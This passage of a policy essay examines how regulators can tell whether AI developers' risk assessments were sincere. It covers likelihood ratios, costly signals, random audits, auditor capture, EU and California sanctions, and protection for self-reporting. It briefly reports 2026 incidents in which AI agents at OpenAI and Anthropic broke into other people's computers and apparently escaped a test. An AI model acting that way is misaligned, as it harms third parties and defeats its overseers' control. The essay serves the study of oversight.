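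Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what the company knows, and says Congress should want to read METR's full report. This would let Congress see the redacted material without making it public. But subpoenas are poorly suited to routine supervision, because a committee of politicians can't examine every model and might leak whatever suits it.

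### Secrecy, and evaluators who need the company's permission

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a fairly good reason to withhold material from the public. If its researchers have found a faster way to train models, publishing it would help every rival, including those with weaker safeguards. This is a much weaker reason to withhold material from a regulator, which doesn't train models, though officials may later take jobs with competitors. A developer could reasonably ask officials to read the most sensitive material on its premises and take away only notes.

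Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own view of hard questions, and developers could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Cotra also argues that if METR or another evaluator published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether its investigation was rigorous or lenient, and companies could more easily get away with hiring lenient evaluators.

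Developers can often meet much of this demand without giving up their secrets. Details of how a company monitors its agents would help a rival be safer but mostly wouldn't help it build a stronger model. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to share because the evidence is itself sensitive. Even then, a company can usually publish how sure it is, as in "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2", without revealing its methods to competitors.

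Evaluators also have reasons to go easy on the companies they review. METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria address money better than access. An evaluator whose work is studying frontier companies from the inside needs those companies to keep giving it access.

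David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis and reported in 2009 that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. The same could happen to METR's staff. Unlike those supervisors, they do not work for a public body with legal powers, and a developer can send them away.

So far METR has not behaved like a captured evaluator. It published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold while METR's team still hoped to keep working there. That is encouraging, but it is one case, at a company that had invited scrutiny. METR also acknowledged, after its first review of this kind in 2025, that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

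A regulator can make evaluators less dependent on the developer by approving who does the work and requiring the developer to keep them for a fixed term, whatever they find. It can also ask the evaluator for a list of every request that the developer refused or answered only in part. METR helpfully described the evidence it could not publish. A list of refusals would also identify evidence it never saw, which an official with the power to demand documents could request first.

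## Weighing the signs and choosing a response

After these checks, an official reviewing Heron's assessment will have mixed evidence. Suppose the team finished the assessment after managers had approved the release, and copied much of it from an older report, but also published an alarming result that it could have hidden. The official has to judge how likely the assessment is to have been perfunctory, and then decide how to respond.

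### How much a sign should count

A sign is useful only if it appears more often in bad-faith assessments than in good-faith ones. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of bad-faith assessments that show the sign divided by the share of good-faith assessments that show it. If the ratio is 1, the sign is worthless, however bad it looks. Spelling mistakes, for example, are probably about as common in good-faith assessments as in bad-faith ones.

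In this example with invented numbers, 20% of assessments are perfunctory. The team finishes after the launch decision in 70% of the perfunctory assessments and 20% of the rest, so lateness has a likelihood ratio of 70/20, or 3.5. Before a regulator checks the date, the odds that an assessment is perfunctory are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A late date multiplies the odds by 3.5, giving 0.875, which is a probability of 47%. A second sign with the same ratio raises the odds to 3.06 and the probability to 75%, as long as late assessments are no more likely than punctual ones to show the second sign, both among perfunctory assessments and among the rest.

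| Out of 1,000 assessments | Perfunctory | Other | Share that are perfunctory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Late | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Late, with an independent sign of equal strength | 98 | 32 | 75% |
| Late, with copied text, where rushing causes both | 112 | 128 | 47% |

In the last row, only rushed teams finish late, and 80% of rushed teams copy old text, whether or not they are sincere. The official already knows from the late date that the team was rushed, so the copied text gives no further evidence about whether the team was sincere. An official who counted both signs would put the probability at 75% when it should still be 47%.

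Real signs will usually overlap only in part. For each new sign, a regulator can ask whether it would be surprising if the team had simply been short of time. A rush easily explains a late date, copied text and few test runs, but not why all the results missing from the report are bad.

The absence of a sign counts too. In this example, the chance that a punctual assessment is perfunctory is about 9%.

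Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these signs appears in honest AI assessments, so the ratios are uncertain. If the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 5, a late date raises the probability of bad faith to between 33% and 56%. That range is too wide to support an accusation, but it is enough to justify a phone call.

The ratio also depends on which failing the official suspects. A long report full of correct figures is good evidence against a perfunctory assessment but almost none against a strategically narrow one.

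### Signs that are expensive to fake

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers could learn something about applicants from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. This works if studying is easier for able people than for others, so that only the able find it worthwhile. The difference matters because a signal that is equally hard for everyone to send shows only who has the means to send it.

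The computing time spent on an assessment does little to show good faith, because a sincere developer and an insincere one pay the same for it. Letting an official pick any 30 runs from the test log is better evidence. It costs much less, but a developer with something to hide risks being found out.

| Sign of good faith, from cheapest to most expensive to fake | What faking it would take |
|---|---|
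| Every heading filled in, and promises to monitor misuse | A few days of writing |
| Very large numbers of test runs | Money |
| A long list of objections with answers | Feeble objections that still look serious to an expert |
| Thresholds filed before testing | Secret tests beforehand, with no trace in the computing records |
| Internal records that agree with the assessment | Dozens of employees keeping to the same false account, including those who later leave |
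| A product delayed or restricted because of a finding | Giving up the revenue |

This order is a matter of judgement, and a clever company can make some of the signs easier to fake. For example, it could blame a safety finding for a delay it needed anyway because the product wasn't ready. Still, an official with limited time should give most weight to the signs near the bottom of the table.

### What developers learn from a published checklist

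If a regulator published its list of signs, consultants would soon sell templates that avoid all of them, and companies would move the approval meeting to the day after the assessment's date. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. If late dates appeared in 25% of perfunctory assessments instead of 70%, and still appeared in 20% of the others, the likelihood ratio would drop to 1.25. A late date would then raise the probability that an assessment was perfunctory from 20% to only 24%.

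Regulators should not keep the list secret, because companies need to know what the law expects of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that follows official guidance will only have to put any failure right for the future. That is fair to sincere companies, but it gives insincere ones a strong reason to follow the guidance to the letter and do nothing else.

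Banking supervisors have had this problem with banks' own risk figures. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and the result helps determine how much capital they must hold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how banks chose favourable assumptions, and how the international Basel rules then added a floor, so that a bank's own figure can no longer count for less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method.

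An AI regulator could copy this by requiring a standard test alongside the developer's own and limiting how much more reassuring the developer's result may be than the standard result. But developers would then train their models for the standard test.

A published checklist does the least damage when its items are hard to fake. Developers who respond to it by testing a version of the model without refusals have done something useful, whatever their motives. The regulator can also publish the standard but withhold which questions it will ask and whose work it will examine.

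#### Unannounced questions

An official might phone Heron's testing team to ask why the runs stopped after 60 attempts, or request the score curve for one task by the next afternoon. Such requests take the regulator almost no effort, and people who did the work can usually answer in a few minutes. Anyone else would have to invent an answer.

A poor answer is also easy to misread. The only engineer who knows the answer may be away, and a nervous employee with a lawyer on the call can sound evasive about good work. Officials should therefore follow up a poor answer with a written question. Companies will have learned the usual questions after a few years, so officials should base their questions on the details of each report.

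#### Random deep audits

If a regulator audits only the assessments that look bad, it will never examine a strategically narrow one that looks excellent. Choosing some audits at random solves this. It also shows how common poor assessments and each sign are, which is the information missing from the invented example. These estimates will take time to become precise, though. If 20 random audits found four poor assessments, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

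Whether audits deter cheating depends on the size of the fine as well as the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping tests, and the regulator audits one assessment in ten and always detects the omission. Ignoring damage to the company's reputation, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings.

The auditors need checking too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with several hundred polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors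 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but all of the changes would be possible in AI auditing.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend similar protections, including terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, new ways to pay auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They warn that auditing could otherwise become a checkbox exercise, and regulators would then have to judge whether the audit, as well as the risk assessment, was done in good faith.

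#### Forecasts and outcomes

A developer can also commit to forecasts. For Heron, it might put a 5% chance on an outsider getting past the filters within three months, or on a new tool raising the model's hacking score above the threshold. If a developer gives 20 independent events a 5% chance each and four happen, it was either very unlucky or overconfident, since with accurate forecasts four or more would happen less than 2% of the time.

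The regulator should choose some of the forecasting questions, because a company left to itself will forecast things it already knows. The questions also have to cover reasonably common events, since a developer could be badly wrong about catastrophes for years before one happened. The method is therefore a good check on a company's general honesty about uncertainty but a poor one on its worst-case claims. It is also too slow to help with a model being released this month.

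### From a question to a fine

How sure an official needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *C* is the harm from acting against a sincere developer and *M* is the harm from leaving a poor assessment unchallenged, it makes sense to act when the probability of bad faith exceeds *C*/(*C* + *M*). If an unnecessary retest does a third as much harm as an unchallenged poor assessment, the threshold is 25%, and the late date alone is enough to order a retest of Heron. If wrongly fining a company is nine times as bad as failing to fine one that deserves it, the threshold is 90%, and even two independent signs are not enough.

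| Response | Evidence that would justify it | EU power | Power in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | A single sign, even a weak one | Informal dialogue, then a formal request for information | Investigative subpoena |
| A required retest | One fairly strong sign, or a doubtful result close to a threshold | An order to comply with the duty to evaluate the model | None in SB 53 |
| An outside audit | Several independent signs, or a retest that contradicts the developer | Evaluation by independent experts, with access to the model | None in SB 53 |
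| Restrictions | Credible evidence that the model is dangerous | An order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None in SB 53 |
| A fine | Proof of a violation, after the developer has had a chance to answer | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit |

A regulator restricts a model because it may hurt people, so a restriction can be as necessary after an honest error as after a lie. If Heron might be able to shut down hospitals, waiting until the official is 90% sure would be reckless. A fine is a response to the developer's conduct, so the regulator can wait for proof before imposing one.

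A clean audit should lower an official's suspicion, but it can't prove that the developer assessed its risks in good faith. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

#### The EU's sanctions

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows the Commission to fine a provider that supplies misleading information, breaks the rules, refuses access to its model or ignores an order. Negligence is enough in each case, so the Commission never has to prove bad faith. The provider's honesty can still affect the amount, which must be proportionate and depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under the Code. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider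 its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can also settle. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that if a company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the matter. He warns that if these talks end in vague assurances, other developers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

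#### California's sanctions

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the statute, sets a penalty for large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is low for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum is $300 million. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, the expected cost of a single $1 million penalty would be $100,000, far less than the $5 million a developer might save by skipping tests.

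*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more favorable to SB 53, describing it as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but agrees that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

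### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin by talking to companies and escalate only if that fails. They pictured the responses as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most often used, at the bottom, warnings and penalties higher up, and the loss of a licence at the top. If a company reforms, the regulator moves back down. Punishing first tends to make cooperative firms defensive. Relying only on persuasion invites less cooperative firms to exploit the regulator, and persuasion works better when companies know that harsher responses are available.

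The AI Office follows roughly this approach. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The first formal requests then went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

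Some developers got no security request from the European Commission. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen explained this by the close dialogue the Commission had already held with them. Such dialogue is a weak reason to ask fewer questions, even though relying on it saves a busy office time, because an insincere company can attend friendly meetings as easily as a sincere one. Cooperative developers should stay in the pool for random audits.

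The pyramid also depends on the regulator having several chances to act. That is reasonable for a factory with small, recurring leaks, but much less so for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* quotes an enforcement policy under which the regulator normally escalates as problems become more frequent or severe, but can use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

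In California, the Attorney General can ask questions or sue, but SB 53 provides none of the enforcement pyramid's middle steps. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator with few options will often do nothing, because the drastic one seems excessive for most offences.

### Punishing the developers that own up

Officials reacted quickly to the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, the day Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, and California followed on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating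 both developers, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

Each of these reactions is easy to defend, since the models had broken into other people's computers. But the reactions may discourage a developer that has just found a smaller incident from reporting it if no one outside has noticed. The developer may not even have a duty to report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, explains that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The statute counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

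If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover its fault, and the fine would be $20 million, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $2 million. That is ten times cheaper than disclosing the fault if disclosure brings the same fine. To make disclosure worthwhile, the regulator would have to cut the fine for disclosed faults to below $2 million or raise the chance of discovery. At a 50% chance, a fine just under $10 million for disclosed faults would be enough. Protection for disclosure and random audits therefore work better together than either does alone.

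#### What aviation gained by protecting reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes names from the reports. Pilots who report within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if their violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

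A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so we can't credit the protection alone for the increase. The increase shows that controllers became more open, but it doesn't show that flying became safer.

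#### The case against protection

A company may save money by hiding a danger, whereas pilots who hide one risk their own lives. AI developers are therefore better compared to airlines, which had a separate FAA programme that let them avoid fines by disclosing violations and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for another eight days, on 1,451 flights. Six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. The Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA's local office and the airline.

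Other evidence is more favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that American companies that reported their own environmental violations to regulators went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. These companies may have been more conscientious to begin with, but if so, disclosure was at least a fair sign of good faith.

The Southwest case suggests that leniency should come with conditions. A regulator could sharply reduce the fine for a fault that a developer reports promptly, before anyone asks about it, and fixes by an agreed date. It should keep the power to restrict the model in the meantime, and give no reduction for deliberate concealment or a repeat of the same fault. SB 53 offers some protection by exempting incident reports from California's public-records law, but it doesn't reduce penalties for developers that come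 forward. Brundage and colleagues would also extend legal protection to good-faith safety researchers and auditors, as long as this doesn't leave a gap in liability.

### False accusations, small firms and weak regulators

In the invented example, 160 of the 300 late assessments were not perfunctory. If a regulator supervised 30 developers with the same proportions, it would see about nine late assessments, and about five of them would come from developers that had done the work. Publicly accusing all nine would be unjust to those five and would encourage safety teams to let lawyers write their reports. The early steps should therefore be private, and the official should write down which innocent explanations would account for the evidence and how the company could prove them.

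Signs that depend on resources are especially unreliable for small developers. Suppose 70% of perfunctory assessments report very few test runs, but so do 60% of honest assessments from small firms. The likelihood ratio is then less than 1.2, so an official who saw a 20% chance that an assessment was perfunctory would raise it to only 23% after seeing few test runs. Officials do better with signs that a small firm could easily avoid, such as failing to say where it stopped testing.

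Small firms face no fines under SB 53, even if they lie. The EU can fine them up to €15 million, which is 75% of a year's turnover for a company that takes in €20 million. Only the requirement of proportionality protects such a company from a ruinous fine.

Regulators are also short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began. With more than 30 companies to question, the unit has about one person for each. Christoph cites a recommendation to increase the EU's supervisory staff for these models to at least 160 by 2030. Until then, a few deep audits a year will probably achieve more than a quick look at everything, because no developer can count on its own assessment getting only a quick look.

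Few people understand how to judge a risk assessment, and they take jobs both in government and at developers. *Trust but Verify* advises on how to carry out SB 53. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the paper is at OpenAI. Officials who may want a job at a developer have a reason to be lenient with it, though none of this suggests that the paper's advice was biased.

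A regulator can also be too harsh for bad reasons. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* raises the possibility that a powerful authority could retaliate against AI companies that fall out of political favour. Waiting periods before officials join the industry help prevent undue leniency, and the right to a hearing and an appeal helps prevent persecution. Choosing some audits at random helps prevent both, because officials then can't spare a friend or single out an enemy.
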